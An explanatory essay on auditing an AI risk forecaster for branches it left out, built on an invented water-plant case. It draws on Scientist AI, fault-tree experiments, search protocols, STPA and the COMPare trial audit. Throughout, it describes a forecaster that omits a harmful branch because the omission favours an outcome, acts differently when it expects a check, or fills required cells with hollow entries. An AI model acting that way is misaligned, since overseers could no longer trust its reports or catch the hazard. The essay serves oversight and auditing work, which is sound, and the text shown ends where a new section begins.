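# Auditing what an AI risk forecaster left out of its search

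## What an AI risk forecaster does and how a branch goes missing

AI risk forecasting means using an AI system to work out what could go wrong if someone takes a particular action, such as licensing a drug or putting software in control of a machine. The system, called the forecaster, searches for possible consequences of the action and reports them, often with a probability for each. The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on the report.

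Such a report can mislead an overseer even if every consequence it lists is real and every probability is reasonable, because it may omit the consequence that should have stopped the plan. The forecaster may have missed that consequence by accident, or left it out because the omission favours some outcome. An audit for omissions gathers evidence about both possibilities. Many of its methods come from systematic reviewing, a discipline within medical and social research whose practitioners have long had to ask what their own searches missed.

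Risk managers already treat finding consequences as a separate stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During identification, risk managers find the sources of risk, the events and their consequences. During analysis, they estimate how likely and how severe these are. An event that nobody identifies is never assigned a probability, and every later stage omits it.

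### From a question to a tree of branches

Take an invented case. A city wants to let an AI agent control the chemical dosing at its water plant: chlorine to kill germs, a coagulant to clump the dirt so that filters catch it, and a phosphate that coats the inside of old pipes and keeps their lead out of the water. Before it signs, the city asks a forecaster what could follow. (The plant, the forecaster and every figure about them are made up.)

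The forecaster first proposes candidates by prompting itself with questions on many topics, such as equipment, staff, attackers and weather, and by reading accident reports through a search tool. It writes each idea down as a short statement, such as "the chlorine sensor drifts and the agent overdoses", and ends up with 6,500 statements. Many repeat one another in different words, and many more are trivial or far-fetched. The forecaster merges 500 of them into 40 branches and rejects the other 6,000.

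A branch is one distinct path from the action to an outcome that matters. In one branch, the agent trims the phosphate to meet a cost target, the staff do not notice for six months, and lead in people's tap water passes the legal limit. To estimate a branch's probability, the forecaster estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it, then multiplies them. If the three steps here have probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the branch has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 per cent, over the period the question specified.

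The forecaster then writes its report, the consequence analysis, which is a tree of events that could follow from the action. In this case the tree has 40 branches. The search log is the full record of the prompts, tool calls, candidate consequences, merges and rejections behind the report. An overseer may or may not be able to see the log.

The overseer would most like to know the report's recall, which is the share of all relevant branches that it contains. If 50 relevant branches exist and the city's report contains 40 of them, recall is 80 per cent. The overseer can count the 40 but can't tell from the report that there are 50. Suppose from here on that the lead branch is one of the ten missing.

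### Scientist AI as a worked design

A forecaster can be an ordinary chatbot with a careful prompt. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate design called Scientist AI, specified by researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The design is a useful example because its parts have separate jobs.

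The forecaster's core is a Predictor, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior over causal models of the world and updating on a fixed body of data. Before training, a separate process labels each item in that data as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or a record that somebody made a claim. If the maker of the dosing agent writes that its product has never overdosed a city, the process stores this as "the maker wrote that…", and the Predictor separately estimates the probability that the claim is true.

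An Explainer works alongside the Predictor. Given a query, it proposes a small set of statements that would help explain the answer. For the query "lead at the tap passes the legal limit within a year", it might propose "the agent cuts the phosphate to save money" and "many houses still have lead pipes". The Predictor judges how likely those statements are to be true. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the probabilities. It can also show the statements to a reader as a trace of the reasoning.

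Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to reduce the computation needed to answer a query that somebody has already posed, not as a machine that lists consequences. To turn Scientist AI into a forecaster for the water plant, an engineer would have to add something that raises the queries. The design allows for this with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and other tools and must make its choices by explicit, auditable criteria. The scaffold could therefore omit a branch even if the Predictor answered every query honestly.

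The guardrail is another use of the Predictor. In the formal version, it compares two forecasts of some harm H, one if the system releases an answer and one if it withholds it. The comparison is in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If release would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the system withholds the answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, extends the idea to other AI systems. The guardrail would examine those systems' actions and block them if it predicted harm.

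As an invented example, suppose the Predictor estimates a 1 per cent chance of a lead violation at the water plant within a year if the present staff keep control, and a 4 per cent chance if the agent takes over. The log-odds rise by about 1.42, from −4.60 to −3.18, so a guardrail with α set at 1 blocks the handover. If the Predictor's estimate does not account for the phosphate and stays near 1 per cent, the guardrail allows the handover. The guardrail also allows the handover if the designers, who must fix H in advance, wrote an H that covers only chlorine poisoning.

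Scientist AI is a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues describe several of its parts, including the sorting of the data, only as requirements that a working system would have to meet. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate the core components using computing power donated by the chipmaker Nvidia.

Even with a finished version, the overseer would still have work to do, because an honest answer can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if no preference about outcomes shapes it. They put harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes out of scope, and they leave open whether the data would let even the ideal posterior identify the hazards that matter. Their safety theorem concerns harms that require many wrong answers in a coordinated pattern, whereas the lead in the city's taps requires only one missing branch. A forecaster with no preference about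 outcomes would have no reason to hide that branch, but its search could still miss it.

### Where a branch disappears

The lead branch could have dropped out at any of three points in the search, and what an auditor can find afterwards depends heavily on which one.

The forecaster may never have proposed the phosphate branch. In that case, none of the 6,500 statements mentions phosphate, and even a complete search log contains no trace of the gap. Only a comparison with something outside this search could reveal the missing branch.

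A branch can also go missing because the forecaster proposed it and then rejected it. The line "agent reduces phosphate dose" is then among the 6,000 rejections, perhaps with the reason "affects cost only". The evidence exists, but finding it is laborious because somebody has to pick out one bad rejection from a very long list of mostly good ones. A branch that the forecaster keeps in a draft and cuts in the last edit also counts as rejected.

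Third, a merge can leave the branch unrecognisable. Suppose the forecaster folds "agent reduces phosphate dose" into a branch called "water falls short of quality targets", next to statements about taste, colour and cloudiness. The log still lists the statement among the 500 that reached the report, but nobody reading the report would learn that children might drink lead. A fair test of a merge is whether a reader who sees only the finished branch could say what goes wrong, how bad it would be and where someone might step in to prevent it, and here the reader could say none of these.

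### Chance, habit and stake

Knowing where a branch disappeared is not enough to explain why. Sometimes the cause is chance, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. A search that missed the phosphate on Monday might find it on Tuesday.

Habit can also skew a forecaster's search in the same direction every time, even when the forecaster has nothing to gain. If its training data contain many stories about chlorine leaks and hackers and few about slow chemistry in pipes, it will keep finding leaks and hackers. Human experts have such habits too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists common ways in which technical risk assessors overlook or misjudge a path to disaster. Assessors forget how human error can affect a machine, are slow to see harm that builds up gradually, and miss single events that disable several safeguards at once. For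 example, at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

Lastly, the forecaster may have a stake in the outcome. If its training led it to favour the city's approval of the plan, it might drop the lead branch because including it would cause the city to reject the plan.

A missing branch is a motivated omission if its absence depends on whether reporting it would help or hurt an outcome the forecaster favours, and an accidental omission otherwise. Accidental omissions can come from habit as well as chance. These definitions describe behaviour and imply nothing about consciousness. To tell the two kinds apart, an auditor can ask whether the branch would reappear if reporting it had a different effect on the favoured outcome, while the branch and the evidence for it stayed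 the same.

That question matters a great deal in borderline cases. Suppose a forecaster was trained to please human graders who disliked alarming reports, and its analysis of the water plant leaves out the lead. It is unclear whether this omission is motivated. Bengio and colleagues consider this general type of training hazardous because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, and LawZero says it causes problems ranging from flattery to deception.

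Whether the omission is accidental or motivated depends on what the forecaster learned in training. It may have learned a plain aversion to alarming sentences. It would then write about poisoned children less often in short stories as well as safety reports, and would continue to do so even if its graders began to reward alarm. The omission isn't aimed at any outcome, so it counts as accidental, even though it biases every report in the same direction. Alternatively, the forecaster may have learned to leave the branch out when silence wins approval and include it when candour does. That omission is motivated because its aim is approval, even though the forecaster is indifferent to who doses the city's water. The graders had the same preference in both cases, but only the second forecaster changes its behaviour when the consequences of speaking change.

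This also limits what an overseer can infer from a pattern. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognised in behaviour that reliably produces an outcome unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The alarm-averse forecaster reliably produces reassuring reports because graders' scores favoured them during training. A consistent bias is therefore good evidence that something in the forecaster's history selected for it, but weaker evidence that the forecaster itself is pursuing anything now. The difference matters for testing, because a forecaster with a stake in the outcome may behave well wherever it expects a check, whereas a habit would persist under testing.

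### Why a careful reader does not see the gap

Even a competent overseer may not notice that something as important as lead is missing. The classic evidence comes from fault-tree experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978, and that Slovic and colleagues recount. A fault tree starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. This is the opposite direction from a consequence analysis, but the reader must likewise judge whether the branches are complete.

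One group of college students saw a fault tree for a car that would not start. It had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees from which the experimenters had cut three of the six named causes. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category. The experimenters warned them in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

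A reader who noticed the cuts would have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". The last column shows what share that category should then have had, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Readers | Tree | Number of people | Share given to "all other" | Share after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Full | 93 | .078 | |
| Students | Without starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | .140 | .468 |
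| Students | Without battery, fuel, engine | 26 | .227 | .611 |
| Mechanics | Full | 13 | .060 | |
| Mechanics | Without starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | .215 | .441 |

Most of the missing branches' share went to the causes still shown. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures, compared with 43 per cent among those who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief. In a second study, the researchers found the same neglect, and people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. This second result should worry an overseer more, because it suggests a missing branch can lower a reader's estimate of the total danger.

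The mechanics had about fifteen years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people, though the figures suggest they did slightly better. In the tree that both groups saw, the branches that were cut had accounted for about 39 per cent of the failures for students and 38 per cent for mechanics. After the cuts, the students moved roughly a sixth of that share into "all other problems" and the mechanics about two fifths. A sample of 16 mechanics is too small to make this difference reliable, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, and still did not adjust fully. An experienced water engineer reading the forecaster's report would probably do better than a city councillor, but neither could be relied on to notice that the report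 left out lead.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for why readers don't notice that causes have been cut from a fault tree. The first was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes missing from the page come to mind less easily. To isolate this effect, they observed people generating causes for themselves. The second was ambiguity. When a cause could belong under more than one heading, readers can assume that a missing cause is covered by a remaining category. They studied this by having people sort causes into categories. The third was credibility, the assumption that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important, which they tested by varying how believable a cover story was. They found that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this type, and that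 ambiguity made the problem worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect.

The result on credibility suggests that warning readers to trust the tree less may not help. They seem to overlook the gap because the missing items do not occur to them, and distrusting the tree would not by itself bring those items to mind. The finding on ambiguity fits the problem of bad merges, since a heading as loose as "water falls short of quality targets" makes it easy for a reader to assume that lead is included. An overseer therefore needs some source of evidence about missing branches other than a close reading of the report.

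### What systematic reviewers do

A systematic review collects all the research on one narrow question, using a method fixed in advance. A team that wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes first writes a protocol, a dated plan that names the databases it will search, the search terms and the rules for which trials count. The searches may return thousands of records. Two people usually screen them independently, and the team records why it excluded the trials that came close, then assesses and combines the few dozen that remain. An ordinary expert review skips these steps and cites what the expert happens to know. Systematic reviewers adopted them because, like someone overseeing a forecaster, they have to deal with both accidental and deliberate omissions. Their searches miss some trials, and other trials go unpublished, or are published without one of their outcomes, because the result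 disappointed someone. Like a forecaster, reviewers also produce a long list of candidates, a short list of survivors and a record of what happened in between. However, trials exist before anyone searches for them and are easy to count, while possible consequences are not catalogued anywhere, and a forecaster can split one branch into three or merge three into one. Any count of missing branches therefore depends partly on how finely someone chose to divide the tree.

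## Writing the search protocol before the forecaster starts

Before the forecaster starts, the city should make as many of the choices that shape the search as it can, including how finely to divide the tree, and record them in a dated protocol. Otherwise the forecaster can defend almost any omission afterwards. If it left out phosphate, for example, it can reply that phosphate was outside the scope, that the risk was too small to list, or that another heading already covered it, and the city will have no earlier rule to check the reply against.

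### What goes into the protocol

Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA-S*, list 16 things that systematic reviewers should report about a search. They started with 405 candidate items from 61 sources and narrowed them down through three rounds of expert surveys, a conference and public comment. They wrote the list for reporting finished searches, but reviewers can also use it as a detailed model for the search section of a protocol.

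Most of the items carry over to a forecaster with little change. The last column fills them in for the water plant.

| What reviewers report under PRISMA-S | What the city fixes for the forecaster | The city's entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Each database, and the platform used to search it | Model version, and the software and settings it runs under | One dated version, a fixed randomness setting, no memory of earlier chats |
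| Websites, study registers, reference lists and people consulted | Tools and sources | Plant drawings, two accident databases, web search |
| Full search strategies, exactly as run | Prompts, word for word | 60 opening prompts, plus a log of every prompt the forecaster writes for itself |
| Limits, with the reason for each | Topics, harms or periods left out | Harms that begin after ten years, because the contract ends then |
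| Dates and updates | Date of each run, and what would trigger a new one | New runs if the maker changes the dosing agent |
| Peer review of the search | A second searcher's check of the plan | A water engineer and a librarian, before the first run |
| Number of records from each source | Number of statements from each run and source | Separate counts for five runs, each from a fresh start |
| Method of removing duplicates | Rule for merging | Merge only statements with the same fault, the same harm and the same chance to step in |

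Reviewers name the platform as well as the database because the same database can return different results through different search software. Similarly, the city learns little from a model's name unless it also knows which instructions and tools the model was given. The exact wording of each prompt matters too. "What could go wrong with the chlorine system?" and "What could go wrong with the dosing?" are similar, but only the second allows an answer about phosphate. Human reviewers are bad at recording these details. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a study in which even reviews with a librarian co-author reported a reproducible search only 64 per cent of the time. A forecaster has less excuse for an incomplete record, since its software can copy every prompt into the log automatically.

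The number of runs matters more than it would in a literature search, because a forecaster may come up with different ideas each time. A database normally returns the same list for the same query, so a reviewer has no reason to repeat it on the same day. If the forecaster could run ten times and hand over five, it could choose the five that never mentioned lead. The city should therefore set the number of runs in advance and insist on seeing all of them.

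The city also has to decide when a run may stop. Reviewers who search the open web often decide in advance how many results they will read, and under PRISMA-S they state the number and the reason. The city might let each run stop once 200 statements in a row have added no new branch, though statistical stopping rules can improve on a round number like this. When a run stops also depends on the rule for merging. If the forecaster may fold phosphate into "water falls short of quality targets", phosphate doesn't count as a new branch and the run ends sooner.

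PRISMA-S covers searching, and reviewers set their rules for excluding studies separately. For a forecaster, "trivial" and "far-fetched" are too vague as reasons for rejection. The city could instead allow a short list of checkable reasons, such as "the plant has no such equipment" or "affects cost only". If the forecaster rejected a cut in phosphate because it "affects cost only", a water engineer reading the log could point out that this is false.

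The hardest rule to write is the one for what the forecaster must report. A rule based on severity is harder to get round than one based on probability. It requires the forecaster to list any path to death, lasting illness or a breach of a legal limit on drinking water, however low a probability it gives that path. If the rule covered only branches above a probability of, say, one in a thousand, the forecaster could drop the branch about lead by estimating it at one in two thousand. The severity rule makes the report longer and adds some silly entries, but the city can move those to an appendix, where they take up little of a reader's time.

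### Why a second searcher should check the plan

Recording a search completely does not make it a good search, and most published searches contain mistakes. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined 353 reviews from January 2018 that had used PubMed, the free search service for medical papers. Of these, 216 did not report their PubMed search fully enough for anyone to check it. Of the 137 searches that could be checked, 92.7 per cent (127) had at least one error, and 78.1 per cent (107) had an error of a kind that affects recall.

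Nearly all of the errors affecting recall were missing words. The reviewers left out synonyms in 54.0 per cent of the searches, other forms of a word, such as plurals, in 49.6 per cent, and entries from the standard list of medical subject headings in 21.9 per cent. Only four searches had a faulty analysis of the concepts themselves.

A language model understands synonyms well when it reads, but it can still leave them out when it types keywords into an accident database. A search for "phosphate" will miss a report whose author wrote only "corrosion inhibitor". Salvador-Oliván and colleagues could check each search against an official list of synonyms, but no such list exists for the consequences of putting an AI agent in control of a water plant.

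The 78.1 per cent figure is the share of searches with an error that affects recall, not a measure of how many records those searches missed. To illustrate the effect on recall, the researchers took a faulty fragment of a real search for each type of error and compared the number of records it returned before and after correction. They did not measure how many relevant studies any review lost, or whether a conclusion would have changed. They also looked only at reviews that were free to read. Reviews in better journals may have fewer errors, but perhaps not many fewer. An earlier study of reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its high standards, found errors in 90.5 per cent of searches, though it used a somewhat different list of errors.

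Librarians respond to this by checking one another's searches before running them. *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (McGowan, Sampson and colleagues, 2016) gives them a structured way to do so and reports evidence that such checks catch errors and bring in additional studies. The experts surveyed for the paper favoured checking the search once it is ready for the main database and before anyone adapts it for others, so that mistakes are not copied across. For the city, that means checking the prompts before anyone rewrites them for a second model or tool. Several questions in the *PRESS 2015 Evidence-Based Checklist*, from Canada's drug agency (CDA-AMC), apply to prompts almost unchanged. The checker considers whether the search matches the question, whether its concepts are too narrow or too broad, and whether an instruction to exclude something will exclude more than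 the searcher intended.

Checking a search can be worthwhile even if few of the records it adds are useful. In a study of 200 rapid reviews, appraised by Duffy and Lefebvre, Spry and Mierzwinski-Urban compared searches before and after peer review. Peer review added records to 75 per cent of the searches they investigated, but only 4 per cent of the added records ended up in the reports. These were quick searches from a single year, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Most of what any broad search finds is irrelevant anyway. The water plant's forecaster rejected most of its own statements too, and the city would willingly read 24 irrelevant additions to find one about lead.

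### A table in which gaps show

A second searcher can still miss what the first one missed. Enumeration offers some protection because it makes the analyst consider every combination of certain items, including combinations nobody would have thought of unprompted. Safety engineers do this in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what. Each command is a control action, and the analyst pairs every control action with each of four ways it can be unsafe.

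Here is an invented row for the water plant. Hazard H1 is germs reaching people's taps, and H2 is harmful levels of chlorine or its by-products in the water.

| Control action | Not provided | Provided, but unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets the chlorine dose | Agent sends no dose command when the pump restarts after a power cut [H1] | Too much: agent raises the dose when the water already holds enough chlorine [H2]. Too little: agent sets a low dose while floodwater is entering the river [H1] | Agent adds chlorine before the filters have removed plant matter, which reacts with it to form by-products [H2] | Agent ends an emergency dose before the chlorine has reached the far end of the pipes [H1] |

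Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. Analysts often write the result where the context should be. For example, "Agent underdoses chlorine, causing illness" does not include when low dosing is dangerous, so nobody in the city can write a rule to prevent it.

If the forecaster has never considered phosphate, an added row for it will be blank, and a city councillor with no knowledge of chemistry can see that. The students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments had no such help, because their trees had no empty box to show that the battery or the starting system was missing.

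A forecaster could still miss the lead branch while filling in every cell of the table. The branch begins when the agent provides too little phosphate, which belongs in the "provided, but unsafe" column, but the forecaster could fill that cell with an overdose and move on. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to consider both excessive and insufficient amounts whenever an action has a quantity. The city should therefore split that column into "too much" and "too little". The agent's three chemicals then need 15 cells instead of 12, and the lead branch goes in the "too little" cell for phosphate.

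STPA is a worst-case method, so under another rule in the handbook, the analyst may not drop an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists. The common excuse that staff would notice therefore doesn't justify leaving out the cut in phosphate.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action falls under one of them. The proof covers the table's columns but not its rows, which depend on whether somebody listed every control action. It also doesn't cover harms that involve no command. They acknowledge in their handbook that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Such a table could therefore miss an event like the cable fire at Browns Ferry.

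### When a language model fills in the table

Filling in every cell is slow. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, a city council might not wait that long for an answer.

Language models can fill in the slots much faster. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA that divides the work between a model and ordinary code. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why the type does not apply.

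The researchers tried five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are old and the counts will have dated, but the spread points to a weakness in the design. The code makes slots only for the controllers and actions that the model has listed, so if the model omits the phosphate pump, the table has no slot for phosphate. A model that lists fewer controllers and actions gets a shorter table that looks just as full.

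The "meta" part of the name refers to a test in which the tool analysed a description of itself. The researchers checked its output for 21 principles of good analysis and 8 safeguards for the system around the model, such as keeping an audit log. A strong pair of models recovered 18 principles and all 8 safeguards, while a weaker pair recovered 12 principles and 3 safeguards. A keyword scanner scored the output, so a model could gain points by using the right words, and longer outputs tended to score higher. With no principles in the prompt, the weaker pair recovered 6 safeguards, twice as many as with the full set of principles. The researchers report this and rightly treat the scanner's scores as poor evidence that better instructions make an analysis more complete.

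A separate experiment gives a better reason to put specific rules in a forecaster's prompt. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad practice, such as inventing citations or dropping one of the four unsafe types, and graded the responses from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no added instructions, 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 principles of good analysis. The grading followed their own rubric, and no practising safety engineers have scored the same material. The experiment supports the claim that detailed rules change what a model writes, but it does not show that the model finds more of the real hazards.

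When one model's responses broke off partway through eight slots, the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable", with a note in the file. An auditor who sees that phrase has to find out whether it records a judgement or an incomplete response. The tool also logs every call to the model, but by default it stores only a hash of each prompt and response, which is a short code computed from the text. A hash can be used to check that a given text is the original, but not to recover the text. To look for omissions, the city needs the full text, which the tool can store on request.

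### A fixed list and an open search

A protocol made up only of the table would give the city a thorough account of only the harms that fit the table's categories. Suppose that after three years with the agent in charge, no one at the plant remembers how to dose by hand. That would matter a great deal when the agent failed, but a table of the agent's commands has no cell for it. The objection is serious because plans to hand control to AI systems are so new that past accidents are a poor guide to what belongs on the list.

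A forecaster given a fixed list can also work out the least it needs to write. In the cell for too little phosphate, it could write "agent underdoses phosphate; water falls short of quality targets". That entry is true and fills the cell, but the reader learns nothing about lead. Code can reject an entry that has no context or names no hazard, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool already flags vague words such as "adequate". A capable forecaster could pass such checks and still write something useless, so someone who understands water treatment has to read the cells, or at least a random sample of them.

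Open search, by contrast, lets the forecaster follow any lead, but nobody can tell what it never considered. According to Mylius, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks relied on roughly this approach in 2025, mentioning workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describing no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius suggests using STPA to check the coverage of other methods, and an overseer can use it to check the coverage of a forecaster's search.

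The forecaster should first search openly, without seeing the table, and hand over its branches before filling in the table. If it saw the table first, it might search only the areas in the table, as the people in the fault-tree experiments mostly considered the causes listed on the page. A language model may behave differently from those people, but putting the open search first takes almost no extra effort.

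Doing both also lets the city use each search to check the other. If the forecaster fills the phosphate cell with a clear account of lead poisoning but never mentioned lead in its open search, the city learns that the open search misses risks the forecaster can find. If the open search turns up the loss of manual skills and no cell fits it, the table lacks a row, which the city can add as a dated amendment while keeping the original version. Reviewers do something similar when they change a search partway through, reporting both versions and the reason for the change. An amendment is suspicious only if it removes something or if nobody can explain why it was made.

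### Who writes it, and what the forecaster sees

The overseer should write the protocol or appoint someone who answers to the overseer. The forecaster should not write it, and neither should the company that sells the dosing agent, because that company wants the contract. In Tetteh and colleagues' design, the model lists the controllers and actions, and it can leave out a whole row. The city can instead take its rows from the plant's engineering drawings, which include the phosphate pump whether or not anyone thinks it important. A different language model might still help draft the protocol, provided a person checks its list against the drawings.

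Few city officials know how to plan a search. *Searching for studies* (MacDonald, Comer and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reviewers involve a librarian or information specialist from the planning stage onwards, and it treats a search of only one database as inadequate. The large differences between models in the STPA experiment suggest a similar rule for forecasters, so the protocol should include more than one model if the city can afford it. Once the water engineer and the librarian have checked the protocol, the city should file a dated copy with somebody outside the project, such as the water regulator.

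The forecaster needs to see the question, the description of the plant, and the rules for merging, rejecting and reporting. If the city hid those rules, a missing branch might mean only that the forecaster had misunderstood what to include. The description should name every piece of equipment the agent will control. In one of Tetteh and colleagues' tests, the weaker pair of models identified no hazard involving a component that a short description had left out. The stronger pair, analysing a different tool, identified hazards that the tool's description didn't mention, but the city should not count on that.

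The city should withhold the table until the open search is over, and should never disclose which cells an expert will read or which branches the city already knows about. Otherwise, a forecaster with a stake in the outcome could concentrate on the parts of the report that the city intends to check.

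## Comparing the report with the protocol and the search log

When the forecaster hands over its report, the city compares it with the dated protocol that it filed with the regulator. The city lists everything the protocol required and marks each item as reported, declared as changed, or missing without mention. The list includes search steps, such as the five runs and the 60 opening prompts, and report contents, such as the 15 cells of the table. The city then uses the search log to find where each missing item dropped out.

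Medical researchers have tried the first half of this procedure on clinical trials. Before a trial starts, its investigators should publicly declare which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and anyone can later compare that list with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials, and most of its rules for matching the two documents also suit an audit of a forecaster.

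### Marking each item

The COMPare team accepted only outcome lists dated before the trial began. They looked first for a protocol and then for an entry in a public trial registry, using the archived version if the entry had been amended. For one trial they found three different lists from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. If the city has a single filed copy, it avoids arguing over which list counts.

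The team matched outcomes by meaning, so an article could word an outcome differently from the plan and still get credit. Two of the 756 discrepancies they recorded were still their own mistakes, because the articles described those outcomes in very different terms. A councillor could make the same mistake with an entry about "corrosion inhibitor" if they didn't know that this is the phosphate. Someone who knows the plant should confirm each apparent absence before the city complains about it.

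An entry also has to cover the right period. One hepatitis C trial was supposed to report a result for four weeks after treatment ended, but the article gave a result for the fourth week of treatment. The journal's editors thought these were the same. At the water plant, the coating inside the pipes might take months to wear away, so an entry about the first week after a cut in phosphate would not count.

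If an article declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, since investigators often have good reasons to change a plan. The team did not judge those reasons, but the city should, because a forecaster can give a false one.

Here are five lines from the city's comparison, all invented.

| Protocol item | In the report | Mark | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, each from a fresh start | Branches from five runs | Reported | Five fresh starts |
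| Web search in every run | A note that web search failed in run 4 | Declared as changed | Error messages from the search tool in run 4 |
| Cell for too little coagulant | "Dirt gets past the filters and shields germs from the chlorine" | Reported | Matching statements in three runs |
| Cell for phosphate applied too late | Blank | Silently absent | No statement on the subject |
| Cell for too little phosphate | "Not applicable" | Silently absent | "Agent reduces phosphate dose", rejected as "affects cost only" |

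A bare "not applicable" counts as silently absent because it gives no reason. If the forecaster had written "not applicable: affects cost only" in the report, the mark would be "declared as changed", and the water engineer would still have to strike out the reason as false.

The COMPare team also counted outcomes that an article had added without saying so. Undeclared additions are suspicious in a trial because investigators who measure enough things will find some that look good by chance. But a forecaster's open search is meant to add branches that nobody listed beforehand, so the city shouldn't treat added branches as faults. The protocol lists every cell of the table but no particular branch of the open search, so the comparison can't reveal a branch that the open search missed.

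### What COMPare found, and what the journals did

Goldacre and colleagues examined every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires articles to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any change. One researcher compared each trial with its plan, a second checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours to assess.

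Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had discrepancies that the article did not declare. The trials had planned 97 primary outcomes, the main results that a trial sets out to measure. The articles reported 76 per cent of these correctly, and another 4 per cent as if they had been secondary. Of 818 secondary outcomes, the articles reported 55 per cent and left out the other 367. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

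The team wrote a correction letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, within the journal's deadline.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | In print, after 150 days on average |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | As online comments |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | As online comments, two also in print |

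The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another, and no journal issued any other formal correction.

The operator of a forecaster could make the same excuses as some of the journal editors. The *New England Journal* said it had no space for every outcome, although the articles in the study added an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones. It also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, but this can take up to seven hours, and a protocol from before the trial was public for only 29 of the 67 trials. *JAMA* said it carefully checked for discrepancies between protocol and manuscript, yet 11 of its 13 trials needed a letter.

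COMPare covered only five prestigious journals over six weeks, and the results may differ at lower-ranking journals. It found an unreported primary outcome in 19 per cent of trials, which is not an unusual rate. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median study found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 31 per cent of trials. An undeclared omission does not prove a motive, and the team did not discuss motives in its letters.

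The investigators had filed plans, and the journals had publicly endorsed a rule against departing from them without saying so, but the journals still published articles with omissions. A fixed plan exposes an omission only if someone compares it with the report, and it leads to a correction only if that person can insist on one. The COMPare team made the comparisons but had no power to require corrections, which the journals could have done but mostly declined to do.

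Like a journal, the city has leverage, because it can refuse to hand over the dosing until the forecaster's operator has accounted for every omission the report doesn't disclose. Its checking should also take less work than COMPare's. Goldacre and colleagues point out that a journal can send an apparent discrepancy back to the authors, whereas outsiders had to be nearly certain before they wrote to the journal. The city should also set a deadline, because a correction that takes 150 days may arrive after the agent has started cutting the phosphate.

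The city should save the original report and the search log before it asks for any correction. A capable forecaster will probably supply the missing branch as soon as someone points out the omission. That improves the report, but if the corrected version replaces the original, nobody can later investigate why the branch was missing.

### Following an absence through the log

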